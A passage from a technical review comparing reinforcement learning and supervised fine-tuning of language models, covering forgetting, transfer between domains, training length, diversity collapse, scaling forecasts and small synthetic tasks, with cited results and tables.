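The success of the KL penalty fits a broader finding that RL disturbs a model's other abilities less than SFT does. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, trying dozens of settings for both GRPO and SFT. They then tested older abilities such as common sense, general knowledge and coding. At similar accuracy on the new task, GRPO, which was always run without a KL penalty, left the old scores almost unchanged, while SFT lowered them, most sharply after training on mathematics.

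Of the quantities Shenfeld and colleagues tested, the KL divergence between the base and trained models, measured on the new task, best predicted forgetting under either method. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image classifier and 71% in language models. In the classifier, changes in weights and internal activations predicted forgetting much less well.

The earlier example of three strategies shows why RL should stay closer to the base model. The base model chooses A, B and C with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Only A and B solve the training problem, so several policies would earn full reward.

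| Policy with full reward | KL divergence from the base model |
|---|---|
| A and B in their original ratio | 0.22 |
| Always A | 0.69 |
| Always B | 1.20 |

RL reweights the model's own samples, which moves it towards the first policy. SFT trains the model to imitate a teacher's examples, so a teacher that always uses B will move it to the last policy. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, policy-gradient training ends at the policy closest to the starting model that earns full reward. The feedback loop behind entropy collapse pushes real models past that point, towards "always A", but that policy is still closer to the starting model than one learned from a teacher with unfamiliar habits.

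A sharper test used the image classifier, which had to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit. SFT forgot less than RL when it was trained on the set of correct labels closest to the base model's own predictions. The protection against forgetting therefore comes from the solution that training reaches, which algorithms other than RL can also reach.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters, and tested which part of GRPO provides the protection. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after training on each of two tasks. In Countdown, the model must reach a target number by arithmetic. REINFORCE, an older policy-gradient method, here rewards correct answers without penalising wrong ones.

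| Method | Gain on Countdown | Average change elsewhere | Gain on instruction following | Average change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on a 70-billion-parameter model's answers | 25.5 | −36.4 | 25.2 | −27.8 |
| REINFORCE | 7.5 | +0.8 | 17.8 | −7.7 |
| GRPO | 60.4 | +0.5 | 18.4 | −3.4 |

Models trained with REINFORCE learned far less of Countdown than those trained with GRPO, but they did not forget more. Penalising failures, or the advantage scaling that comes with it, seems to affect learning more than forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues found the same when they compared on-policy methods with and without negative examples. Removing GRPO's KL penalty also made little difference in *Retaining by Doing*, except when Llama models were trained on instruction following. In all the protective methods, the model learns from its own current output.

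The KL account doesn't easily explain why a model forgot a great deal when it imitated correct answers that it had generated before training began. Shenfeld and colleagues' mathematics implies that a large enough set of such answers is the closest target to the original model among those that earn full reward. Repeating a limited set at a high learning rate may push the model well past that target. When Chen, Razin and colleagues generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data, forgetting mostly disappeared. They also report that the link between KL divergence and forgetting doesn't always hold in their experiments.

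### On-policy data without reinforcement learning

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested both forgetting and transfer by training Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems, using either GRPO or SFT on a larger Qwen model's solutions. On four tests of conversation, common sense, instruction following and false statements, the average score rose from 45.7% to 53.2% after RL and fell to 21.1% after SFT on long reasoning. On four tests of other kinds of reasoning, the average rose from 30.2% to 51.0% after RL and to 45.3% after SFT.

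The 2026 version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, presented at ICML, identifies on-policy training as the main cause of transfer between domains, whether the training signal comes from RL or supervised learning. If that is right, the policy gradient matters for transfer mainly because it trains the model on its own output.

Faulty measurement probably inflates the contrast. After SFT, the 2025 model scored 2.3% on a yes-or-no test of spotting false statements, where guessing would give about 50%. Huan and colleagues report that RL raised the score on the planning test ACPBench from 10.7% to 65.4%, but Cheng and colleagues measured 54.3% for the same base model on the same test before RL. Most of the 55-point gain therefore looks like a change in how the model presents its answers.

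Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, ask whether SFT does worse only because it gets less data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics. RL using GRPO, with eight rollouts per problem, raised the model's average on 12 general reasoning tests from 33.8% to 43.8%. SFT with one correct solution per problem did worse. SFT transferred better when the solutions came from the RL-trained version of the same model than when they came from a stronger 14-billion-parameter model, which supports the case for training on data familiar to the model.

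Hou and colleagues then trained a model with SFT on as many solutions as RL had used, about 138,000, and it did about as well as RL on general reasoning. Adding the roughly 98,000 solutions with wrong final answers helped, and they suggest this is because such solutions still contain useful steps. The best version, with 90% of its data from the RL-trained model and 10% from the stronger one, beat RL. This shows that a supervised loss can pass on what RL produced. It doesn't show that RL is unnecessary, because most of the data came from a model that RL had already trained.

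Formatting may again account for some of the differences. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, the RL model scored 45.7% and the model trained on the stronger model's solutions scored 1.1%, far below the score expected from guessing. That test adds 3.7 points to the difference between their 12-test averages.

*Mind the Domain Gap* (2026) compares Qwen3-4B trained by GRPO with a version trained to imitate the GRPO model's correct solutions, then exposes both to interfering data. After exposure to summarisation data, the imitator retained 92% of its performance and the GRPO model 95%. After exposure to faulty mathematics, the imitator retained 44%, less than the GRPO model. Imitating on-policy data seems to reproduce RL's stability across domains better than its stability within the training domain.

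On-policy data also isn't necessary for transfer. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics solutions from a larger model. One pass through the data reproduced the weak transfer that Huan and colleagues had reported. After eight passes, accuracy had risen from 44.1% to 63.3% on GPQA-Diamond, from 37.5% to 55.1% on a coding test and from 64.2% to 68.9% on instruction following. The weak transfer after one pass was therefore largely due to the short training run rather than to supervised fine-tuning itself. However, the longer training also made it easier to elicit harmful answers from the model.

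### What staying close can cost

A policy that changes only a little on the training problems can still lose a strategy that matters on other problems. Even the closest policy in the example, with a KL divergence of only 0.22, has lost strategy C. Cheng and colleagues prove that, in their model, SFT keeps only the strategies that the teacher demonstrates, so a teacher that always uses A would cause the student to lose B as well. They add that this depends on how well the teacher and student match. The solutions in their experiments came from a Qwen model, which may be why SFT damaged Gemma more widely than Qwen.

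Staying close to the base model also limits what a model can learn from outside sources. On instruction following, SFT on a larger model's answers gained about seven points more than GRPO in both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. But SFT also lowered Llama's performance on other tasks by 27.8 points, compared with only 5.6 for Qwen. Zhou's anchoring method preserved performance on problems the base model could occasionally solve, but made no measurable progress on those it could not solve.

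In an ordinary run, though, keeping the model close to its base need not reduce accuracy much. The KL penalty in the F-GRPO comparison lowered mathematics accuracy by 0.1 points and raised accuracy on the other tests by 2.3. This restriction probably matters more when the new task requires something the base model almost never does.

Changing the optimiser therefore changes transfer even when the reward stays the same, as the optimisation explanation predicts, but the effect looks modest so far. Among the trained Qwen2.5-7B models in the table, accuracy outside mathematics ranges from 14.9% to 19.4%, and unreadable answers could account for part of that range. By comparison, changing only the training problems moved Cheng and colleagues' AIME score by 13 points. Nobody has yet shown that a better optimiser alone can make a model that transfers poorly transfer well.

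## Experiments that change the length of training

A training method can look worse than it is if the run ends early. In Ren and colleagues' supervised experiments, one pass through the mathematics data transferred weakly and eight passes transferred well. Some researchers think the same is true of RL, and that most published runs stop before the model has learned anything new. Others find that RL runs already go on too long, because they keep narrowing the model after its accuracy has stopped rising. Both sides have some good evidence, partly because "length" can refer to several quantities. A longer run involves more updates, more rollouts and usually more repetition of the same problems, which may have different effects.

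### ProRL and the case for longer runs

The best-known long run is NVIDIA's ProRL (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025). The team started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had already learned to imitate R1's solutions, and trained it on a mix of mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that the run took about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours.

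ProRL's KL penalty limits how far the model can move from a reference copy, so the team replaced that copy with the current model from time to time. In the earlier example with β = 0.2, the reweighting formula showed that training to the optimum would raise a success rate of one in a million to only about one in 6,700. Resetting the reference at that point and training to the new optimum would raise it to about 2%. Real runs don't reach these optima, but a run with resets still differs from a run without them in more than length.

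The ProRL paper's main evidence of transfer comes from Reasoning Gym. The trained model solved some BoxNet puzzles, a task absent from its training data that the base model could not solve, and it coloured larger graphs than any it had trained on. Wu and colleagues, several of whom also wrote the ProRL paper, later tested both models with far more attempts per problem. The ProRL model stayed ahead on BoxNet, on graphs with 20 vertices and on a set of one-dimensional pattern puzzles, up to the largest number of attempts they tried. However, the base model overtook it on a task that asks for the total number of legs in a group of animals. With one attempt, the ProRL model solved 28% of these problems and the base model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the base model solved 40% and the ProRL model 30%.

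The first ProRL release gained 36 questions over its base model and lost 163, while the second gained 48 and lost 175. Gains and losses therefore both grew by 12, which would be surprising if more training mainly added abilities.

Wu and colleagues also measured how well each model predicts a stronger model's reasoning, using perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. On AIME 2024 problems that neither model solved, perplexity on Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning rose from 8.76 for the base model to 14.91 for ProRL. Prolonged training made that reasoning less likely, so there is no sign that the model was slowly approaching it, though it could have been approaching some other solution.

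None of these results isolates the effect of the number of training steps. Besides training for longer, the ProRL team used a broad mix of tasks, reset the reference model, widened the clipping limits and filtered out groups with no signal. The logic puzzles in the mix also came from Reasoning Gym, so a new puzzle from that collection shares some of their format. Cheng and colleagues' Qwen model also gained coverage on BoxNet, after only 200 steps of training on mathematics. That model was larger, but its gain shows that progress on BoxNet doesn't always require a very long run.

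Comparing checkpoints from a single run avoids most of these problems. Wu and colleagues did this with 256 attempts per question and found that coverage of AIME 2025 and Minerva rose at intermediate checkpoints but ended below where it started. Whether training appears to raise or lower coverage therefore depends on which checkpoint is compared with the starting model.

### Why progress might come late

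Yao, Yu and colleagues offer a reason why new behaviour might appear only after long training, in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*. They analyse a model choosing one token from a list. Written in terms of rewards, and with an average-reward baseline, their formula makes the expected change in a token's logit proportional to

π(v) · (r(v) − r̄)

where π(v) is the token's probability, r(v) is the average reward after choosing it, and r̄ is the model's average reward overall.

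Suppose a familiar step leads to the right answer 70% of the time, a bad step never does, and a rare step always does. The model chooses them with probabilities 0.5, 0.499 and 0.001, so its average reward is 0.351. The familiar step's logit rises about 270 times as fast as the rare step's, so the gap between them widens. Yao and colleagues call this the exploitation stage. Once the bad step has almost disappeared, the average reward is about 0.7. The familiar step's reward is now about average, while the rare step's is still 0.3 higher. The rare step's probability begins to rise, slowly at first because the change is proportional to that probability.

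This second stage happens only if the rare step leads to the right answer more often than the familiar one. If both always lead to the right answer, both stop gaining probability as the average reward approaches 1, and the rare step never catches up. Longer training might therefore replace an unreliable method with a reliable one, but there is no reason to expect this mechanism to restore variety among methods that already work. Real training also uses finite groups, so the rare step must still be probable enough after the first stage to appear in a sample.

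In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) attribute late progress to the spread of difficulty in the training problems. In their task, a model must apply L operations in order to a starting state, and the reward depends only on the final state. Their one-layer transformer can already carry out any single operation, so it only has to learn through RL which operation comes next. They prove that the model can learn short sequences through policy gradients. Beyond a critical length, the gradient at the start of training is exponentially small, so a model trained only on long sequences barely changes.

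Mixing short and long problems in training can overcome this, because practice on short problems improves the same step used in long problems. In a simplified calculation where the model gets each step right with a fixed probability, its chance of solving a whole problem is as follows.

| Accuracy per step | 5 steps | 50 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 0.5% | Practically 0% |
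| 99% | 95% | 61% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 95% | 37% |

When training mixes all three lengths, the 50-step problems start to provide a strong signal as the model's failures on the 5-step problems become rare. Training on the 50-step problems then improves the model enough for it to learn from the 1,000-step problems. Without the 50-step problems, the model has to improve from 99% to 99.9% accuracy per step using 5-step problems it already solves 95% of the time. Its score on the 1,000-step problems stays near zero for most of this period and then jumps.

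Huang and colleagues prove a formal version of this. Progress is steady if each length in the mix is at most a constant multiple of the one before. If the ratio between neighbouring lengths is very large, training goes through long plateaus separated by sudden jumps. They also trained models to multiply numbers of different lengths. With a smooth range of lengths, the models progressed steadily from short numbers to long ones. With only a few widely spaced lengths, accuracy on the harder ones either stayed near zero for a long time before jumping or never rose.

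A flat score is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned all it can from a run, as the Manufactoria puzzles in *RL Grokking Recipe* also showed. But some of the multiplication runs never left their plateau, and a flat curve doesn't show whether the score will rise later. Adding problems of intermediate difficulty may be a better use of compute than waiting for the score to rise.

The theorem also covers only problems in the training mix. It assumes that short and long problems need exactly the same skill, and that the model already has that skill's components. Those assumptions may hold for longer multiplication, but the theorem does not show whether more training steps on mathematics would help with law.

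### Longer reasoning and more updates

Researchers can also lengthen training by letting the model write more in each rollout. In *Beyond What Seems Necessary*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to solve polynomial equations, with response limits ranging from 128 to 4,096 tokens. They tested it on new polynomials and on a task it was not trained on, arithmetic expressions that mix several operations. With ten attempts per problem, accuracy on polynomials peaked at a limit of 256 tokens and then fell slightly. Accuracy on arithmetic kept improving as the limit rose.

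Xue and colleagues found the same pattern when they allowed every model 4,096 tokens at test time. The longer token limit in training therefore helped by changing what the models learned, not simply by giving them more room during the test.

Under limits of 128 and 256 tokens, the average reward stayed near zero for tens to hundreds of passes through the data. It started to rise when responses suddenly became shorter, and those models ended up giving answers with little working. Under the 4,096-token limit, responses grew longer throughout training. The training curves suggest that a model can learn to answer this narrow family of polynomial questions almost directly, though the habit doesn't carry over to unfamiliar arithmetic.

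A tight token limit also changes which answers are rewarded. Under a limit of 256 tokens, a sound derivation that needs 400 gets no reward, while a correct guess in 20 gets full reward. The experiment therefore tests the effect of rewarding different answers as much as the effect of length. It also doesn't show that the longer limit taught the model a new skill, because the starting model already tended to write out its steps and the short limits may have trained that habit away.

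Xue and colleagues support the result with some theory, including a case where the error can be calculated exactly. A simple transformer estimates the coefficients of a linear equation from examples, repeating the same calculation k times before answering. Suppose the inputs have a variance of 1 or 3 in training and 1.5 in the test. The squared test error per coefficient is 0.0625 for k = 2, 0.0039 for k = 4 and 0.000015 for k = 8. This improvement is not visible in the training error, which is zero for every even k. With more repetitions, the solutions that fit the training data come closer to gradient descent, a general procedure that also works for other variances.

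Xue and colleagues acknowledge that the theory doesn't guarantee such gains in general, since some shortcuts could persist through any number of repetitions. Both of their language-model tasks are also mathematical. But Khatri and colleagues found something similar on a much larger scale. When they raised the limit on response length from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens, an 8-billion-parameter model improved more slowly at first, then overtook the model with the shorter limit on both held-out problems from the training set and a separate benchmark. More updates under the shorter limit would probably not have closed the gap.

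### When more updates narrow the model

The strongest evidence for overtraining comes from Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 competition problems for 20 epochs, with eight rollouts per problem. After epoch 5, performance on the training problems kept rising, from 68.7% to 77.1%, while accuracy on MATH-500 levelled off at around 72%. The table gives the average score on two harder tests, Minerva and OlympiadBench.

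| | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 26.5% | 79.7% |
| Epoch 5 | 37.3% | 75.2% |
| Epoch 20 | 37.7% | 70.6% |

On these tests, accuracy rose by almost 11 points over the first five epochs, while coverage fell by 4.5 points. Over the remaining fifteen epochs, coverage fell by another 4.6 points and accuracy rose by only 0.4 points.

Five epochs here amount to 35 steps, because each step covers 1,024 problems. The whole run of 140 steps is very short by the standards of ProRL, but it went through its problems 20 times, whereas Cheng and colleagues' 200-step runs on 48,000 mathematics problems went through theirs about twice. Some of the disagreement about whether runs are too short or too long may therefore come from counting steps when repetition matters more. Nobody has separated the effects of steps and repetition by training for the same number of steps on a small and a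 large set of problems while tracking coverage.

Chen and colleagues explain the loss with a calculation. Suppose one of eight rollouts on a problem succeeds, and take 1/8 as the model's true success rate. Its chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts is

1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶ ≈ 1 − 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵

so pass@256 on that problem has no room to improve. Further updates can make success more reliable, but they can also make the model's successful answers more alike. By this measure, training on any problem with even one observed success is already overtraining. By the end of the run, 64% of groups had seven or eight successes, up from 16% at the start.

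The true success rate may be well below 1/8, but allowing for that hardly changes the result. If all success rates are equally likely beforehand, one success in eight attempts implies an average pass@256 of 99.9%. Inferring from eight failures that the model can't solve a problem is much less safe. A problem that the model would solve within 256 attempts 99% of the time still produces eight straight failures 87% of the time, so a group of failures often comes from a problem the model can already solve.

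A more serious objection is that the calculation treats each problem separately. It shows that another update on a nearly solved training problem cannot raise pass@256 on that problem, but the update could still help with other problems, which is what matters for transfer. Mathematics training raised coverage of BoxNet, and Huang and colleagues' theorem depends on easy problems making harder ones learnable. Experiments are needed to determine whether updates on solved problems do more good than harm on other problems.

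Chen and colleagues sorted training problems by the number of successes in the current group of eight attempts, then trained separate models, each using only groups with zero, one, four or eight successes. Training only on groups with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's on the harder tests. Training on groups with more successes could lower pass@256, with larger falls as the number of successes increased.

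Ordinary GRPO gets no training signal when all eight answers in a group fail. Chen and colleagues instead gave each failure a reward of −1 and did not subtract the group average, so training made every sampled wrong answer less likely. Because the model never received a reward for a correct solution, the result fits the earlier finding that penalising failures preserves variety, and it is weaker evidence that the model learned new ways to reason.

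### Gains hidden by larger losses

Pass@256 can fall even when the model has learned to solve new problems, if it loses the ability to solve a larger number of others. Chen and colleagues counted both gains and losses on 976 held-out problems, of which the base model had solved 711 within 256 attempts and failed 265.

| | Epoch 2 | Epoch 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Newly solved, out of 265 | 70 | 38 |
| Of those, solved at least twice in 256 attempts | 27 | 17 |
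| Of those, solved at least five times | 3 | 3 |

By epoch 20, the model had also lost the ability to solve 152 of the 711 problems that the base model could solve, for a net loss of 114 problems. On this evidence, a fall in coverage doesn't prove that RL taught the model nothing. The model also seems to have learned to solve some problems early in training and later lost that ability, which supports stopping sooner.

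Many of these gains could be luck, however. If a problem's success rate has not changed and it is solved only once in the two sets of 256 attempts, that success is equally likely to fall in either set. With five successes, the chance that all of them fall in the second set is about 3%. Only three of the 38 problems gained at epoch 20 were solved at least five times, and with hundreds of problems tested, a few would reach that number by chance. The losses are much better established, because 32 of the 152 involve problems that the base model had solved at least five times.

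The same counts help assess a decision described in *What Broke & Why*. With 64 attempts at each of 30 problems, a base model solved 20 and its RL-trained version solved 19, none of them among the ten that the base model had missed. The team cancelled a planned longer run, reasoning that more RL would only sharpen the model further. That may have been a sensible financial decision, but ten problems are very few to judge from. If training makes 14% of such problems solvable, as in Chen and colleagues' final count, a set of ten would show no gains about one time in five. The book also notes that the team had not tried ProRL's recipe.

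*Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) followed a single run through 11 checkpoints, sampling 320 solutions to each of 150 problems. The share of workable types of operation that appeared among the model's correct solutions rose from 17.8% in the base model to 53.8% at step 50, then fell steadily to 25.3% at step 275. Between those two steps, the model stopped solving 33 problems and began solving no new ones. The final model solved none of the 33 even with 2,048 attempts at each, while it recovered all of a matched set of problems within 64 attempts. This is a much clearer loss than the one or two AIME problems on which other comparisons depend.

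The final model still covered more types of operation than the base model, so comparing only those two would have shown RL widening the range of solutions, even though the range narrowed for most of the run. Whether RL appeared to widen or narrow the range depended on which checkpoint the researchers chose.

Stopping training early is the obvious remedy, but the best time to stop depends on the measure. Chen and colleagues also tried stopping early with a variant of REINFORCE that gives less weight to successes. On OlympiadBench, stopping at epoch 5 instead of 20 raised pass@256 from 73.7% to 77.4% but lowered pass@1 from 38.5% to 36.3%. They also designed a method that gives most weight to problems with few or no successes and skips those with four or more successes in eight attempts. It matched or beat the base model's pass@256 on all four tests, though its pass@1 on OlympiadBench was 2.5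 points below GRPO's. All these results come from single runs on one mathematics training set, so they don't show whether stopping early protects abilities outside mathematics.

### Predicting what a longer run would do

If progress followed a regular curve, researchers could estimate the value of a longer run without paying for it. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours testing this idea, mostly on mathematics. They fitted the curve

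R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

where C is compute, R₀ the starting score and A the ceiling that the score approaches. Half the total gain arrives by C_mid, and B sets how quickly the rest follows. If B = 1, reaching 90% of the gain takes nine times the compute needed for half of it. If B = 2, it takes only three times as much.

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training an 8-billion-parameter model, and the next 50,000 followed the forecast closely. The run lasted 7,400 steps, more than three times as many as ProRL's, without becoming unstable.

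The ceiling, A, depended on the training method. In one comparison, computing the model's final layer with greater numerical precision raised A from 0.52 to 0.61, while repeated runs of the same recipe differed by only about 0.02. The change removed small mismatches between the software that generates rollouts and the software that trains on them. A plateau can therefore come from rounding errors rather than from the base model, the reward or the limits of RL. The loss function, batch size and response length also changed the ceiling, while other choices, such as how to normalise advantages, mostly affected how fast a run approached it.

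These differences shrank in the final recipe, which combined the best choices. Reverting one choice at a time usually made training less efficient but left the ceiling about the same. Several methods may therefore share a ceiling once none of them has a serious flaw, which would limit how much a better optimiser can add.

Khatri and colleagues fitted their curves to scores on 1,000 problems held out from the training set, so their forecasts predict performance on new problems of the same kind. Scores on AIME 2024 generally rose along with the held-out scores. But with small batches, scores on separate benchmarks stopped improving early while the held-out score kept rising, so the held-out score alone would not have shown that further training had stopped helping on those benchmarks.

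Cheng and colleagues tested whether such curves work outside the training domain. They fitted curves to Qwen's scores up to step 200, then continued both runs (mathematics alone, and mathematics with code) to step 350, almost doubling the compute. They compared the saturating curve with a simpler one in which each doubling of compute adds the same number of points. Up to step 200 the two curves were often almost indistinguishable, so a short run cannot show whether a ceiling is near. After step 200, the mathematics run stayed closer to the simpler curve, while the run with code began to level off, as the saturating curve predicted.

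Forecasts were reliable for mathematics and for the average across benchmarks, but less reliable for coding and planning. The fitted ceilings show part of the problem, because they changed depending on whether compute was measured in GPU-hours or in training steps, when they should have stayed about the same.

| Training data | Test | Score at step 200 | Ceiling fitted to GPU-hours | Ceiling fitted to steps |
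|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | AIME 2024 | 33.1 | 36.1 | 37.9 |
| Mathematics | LiveCodeBench (code) | 35.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Mathematics | ACPBench (planning) | 66.1 | 69.3 | 72.3 |
| Mathematics and code | AIME 2024 | 46.2 | 46.6 | 45.8 |
| Mathematics and code | LiveCodeBench (code) | 36.7 | 48.5 | 38.0 |
| Mathematics and code | ACPBench (planning) | 72.1 | 76.2 | 74.0 |

The ceilings for AIME agree to within two points. After training on mathematics alone, the fitted ceiling for code is 100%, but the curve would take more than a million GPU-hours to get halfway there, so the data effectively don't show where coding scores would level off. With code in the training mix, the two ceilings for LiveCodeBench differ by more than ten points.

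Cheng and colleagues fitted curves to five benchmarks on which Qwen's scores had risen by step 200, but not to the tests on which it got worse, such as tool use and instruction following. They also assumed that transfer is positive in their theoretical justification for the curves. The extrapolation test therefore gives some idea of how far useful transfer might continue, but it does not show whether the damage levels off, grows or reverses with more training.

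## Small worlds with known answers, where several causes are varied

Researchers who invent a task, especially if they also pretrain the model, can know how often the base model already used a particular method and what the best possible score is. Nobody knows either of these in a training run on competition mathematics. The researchers can then change the optimiser, the budget, the training problems or the model's starting skills separately. But the tasks are narrow and the models often tiny, so deciding which results would also hold in a large model takes some judgement.

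### A rare action that RL learns everywhere or nowhere

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues designed their key-and-hammer world so that they could always calculate the right decision. Usually the key opens the chest 80% of the time. In 5% of cases the lock has changed, so the key never works and the hammer does. Every failure looks the same, so the player has to infer which case applies. After k failures of the key, the probability that the lock has changed is

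π(k) = v / (v + (1 − v) · 0.2^k)

where v is the 5% starting probability. The result is 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. With one attempt left, the key wins with probability 0.8 × (1 − π) and the hammer with probability π, so the hammer is the better choice once π exceeds 0.44. The best player therefore tries the key twice and then switches.

The models, most with 10.7 million parameters, learned from 9 million games played by a script that switched with probability π(k). They copied the script closely, choosing the hammer 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two. RL with a pass-or-fail reward changed these figures to 10% and 77%. Both changes were towards the better choice, although RL might have been expected to favour the key in both situations because the key wins most of the rewarded games.

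This worked because the base models already switched fairly often. To make switching rarer, the researchers mixed in games played by a second script that kept using the key until the key had failed four times. They then ran RL 210 times, with seven levels of rarity, three group sizes and ten base models per level. The test covered nine rules, each pairing an obstacle with its usual tool. The model learned to switch for none of the nine rules in 138 runs, for all nine in 53, and for some but not all in only 19.

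The researchers could predict which runs would succeed from the base model alone. For each problem, let q be the base model's chance of switching and winning in one attempt, N the number of attempts in a group, and r the number of times the problem appears in training. The expected number of groups containing at least one such win is

D = Σ r · [1 − (1 − q)^N]

A run with D = 10 has about a 10% chance of learning the switch. The chance rises to 50% at about D = 35 and to 90% at about D = 80.

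The formula explains why large groups did badly. With 102,400 attempts in total, nine of ten runs succeeded with groups of 4, but only one of ten with groups of 256. At 256 attempts per group, a run covers only 400 problems. The lock has changed in about 20 of them, so the hammer can win in at most about 20 groups, which is too few to give the run an even chance of success. Showing each of the 400 problems eight times raised that limit to about 160 groups, and all ten runs succeeded.

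That change also made the run eight times longer, but repetition helped even when the number of groups stayed the same. Six of ten runs succeeded when each problem appeared once, and all ten did when each appeared 32 times. Switching also improved on separate test problems, so the models had not just memorised the training set. In the overtraining experiments of Chen, Zheng and colleagues, repetition reduced the range of problems a model could solve. The two results are compatible, because repetition that helps a model learn one new skill could still crowd out older ones.

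Only three of ten seeds ever learned the switch when the researchers divided the training budget among eight fresh starts from the base model, compared with nine of ten in a single long run.

They then repeated seven of these tests under 12 changes to the training recipe, for a total of 910 runs including those with the original recipe. With a lower learning rate or a simpler optimiser (plain stochastic gradient descent), a run needed two to three times as many successful groups. A very strong KL penalty, or dividing advantages by their standard deviation, multiplied that number by about one and a half. Gradient clipping and model size had no detectable effect. Under every recipe, the number of successful groups predicted the outcome better than the number of attempts or distinct problems did. But the fitted curve did not predict results for lower learning rates or new model sizes, so it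 cannot be used to calculate the threshold for a new model.

Once a model learned to switch, the skill transferred widely. In one run, the model never tried the hammer on one of the nine rules during training, yet its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. This transfer is impressive, but it was between similar problems. The training set included problems with that rule, and all the rules have the same form, so "if the usual tool fails, try the other one" applies to each of them unchanged, whereas mathematics and law don't share a strategy that simple.

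The reward in this world is always correct, so these failures come from too few successes rather than a faulty verifier. A large model also needs successes to learn from, but the all-or-nothing pattern is less likely to appear there, because it learns many skills at once and can usually solve a problem in several ways.

### Optimiser, credit and budget in hidden automata

*When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) compared the optimiser with other causes in an even simpler setting. Most of the experiments used small recurrent networks with about 63,000 parameters, not language models. The networks started with random parameters, so they had no pretrained skills to amplify.

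Each task is a hidden automaton, a machine with a few states that moves between them as it reads symbols. In the parity task, the state records whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. An episode has 4 to 32 symbols. At each step, there is a 50% chance that the network chooses the symbol; otherwise the symbol is random. The network sees the symbols but not the state, and gets a reward only if the final count of 1s is even.

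A network that keeps count can always win if it chooses the last symbol, and wins half the time if it doesn't. The best possible success rate is therefore 75%, compared with 50% for random play. Allchin divides every score by the best possible one, so random play scores 0.67. In a second task, the symbols form a binary number that must be divisible by three, and random play scores 0.48.

Allchin also trained a simple classifier to read the hidden state from the network's internal activity. The "probe gap" is how much more accurate this classifier is than always guessing the most common state. With full supervision, the same kind of network tracked the state perfectly, so the network could represent the state.

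A2C, a basic policy-gradient method, barely beat random play. Before testing PPO, a stronger method, Allchin wrote down two possible reasons and a rule for deciding between them. PPO should help if the optimiser was too weak, while changing how the algorithm shares the reward among earlier steps should help if the problem was having a single reward at the end. One scheme credits every step equally, and the other gives less credit to earlier steps. The table gives averages over five seeds.

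| Optimiser and credit scheme | Parity score | Parity probe gap | Divisible-by-three score | Divisible-by-three probe gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C, equal credit | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| A2C, discounted | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| PPO, equal credit | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| PPO, discounted | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.21 |

The optimiser was the main cause under the rule Allchin had set in advance. Switching to PPO raised every score, while discounting helped A2C on divisibility by three and hurt PPO. But PPO makes four passes over each batch of episodes, so part of its advantage may come from more updates. The test of the reward is also weak, because both credit schemes distribute the same final score and neither gives the network new information.

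With five times as much training, A2C's score on divisibility by three rose from 0.51 to 0.95 and its probe gap from 0.02 to 0.34, about what PPO had achieved with the original amount. On parity, A2C stayed at the level of random play throughout. An experimenter who had tried only divisibility by three would have concluded that A2C just needed more training.

Allchin's suggested explanation for the parity result is that the reward carries almost no information about early choices. Until the network learns to react to the symbols it sees, a single random symbol later in the episode makes even and odd equally likely, regardless of the network's earlier choices. If ten steps remain, the chance that none of them is random is about one in a thousand. Allchin acknowledges that this doesn't prove A2C can never learn parity, and a network that responds to later symbols could avoid the problem.

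Allchin tested the sparse-reward explanation more directly through reward shaping, adding a reward at each step calculated from the value of the hidden state under optimal play. The probe gap reached 0.30 on parity and 0.35 on divisibility by three, about the same as when the network was trained to predict the state. The network therefore learned to track parity with a denser reward, which it had not done with five times the budget. Most real tasks have no such reward, since computing it requires knowing the hidden state and the best way to play.

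An additional learning signal can improve transfer considerably while barely changing the score on episodes of the length used in training. In a task on divisibility by five, Allchin added an extra symbol at each step that revealed the state 10% of the time. Training the network to predict this symbol as well as earn the reward raised its score from 0.90 to 0.93 on episodes of the usual length, and from 0.61 to 0.80 on episodes of 65 to 128 symbols, much longer than any in training.

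Allchin also tested 153 new automata, and the networks failed to learn the state adequately in 106. They still reached 85% of the best possible score in only two of those 106. Networks therefore rarely earned high reward from a shortcut in these tasks, and most of the failures were failures to learn. Language models start with many habits that could serve as shortcuts, so they may well earn high reward this way more often.

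### A sound method that disappears on harder problems

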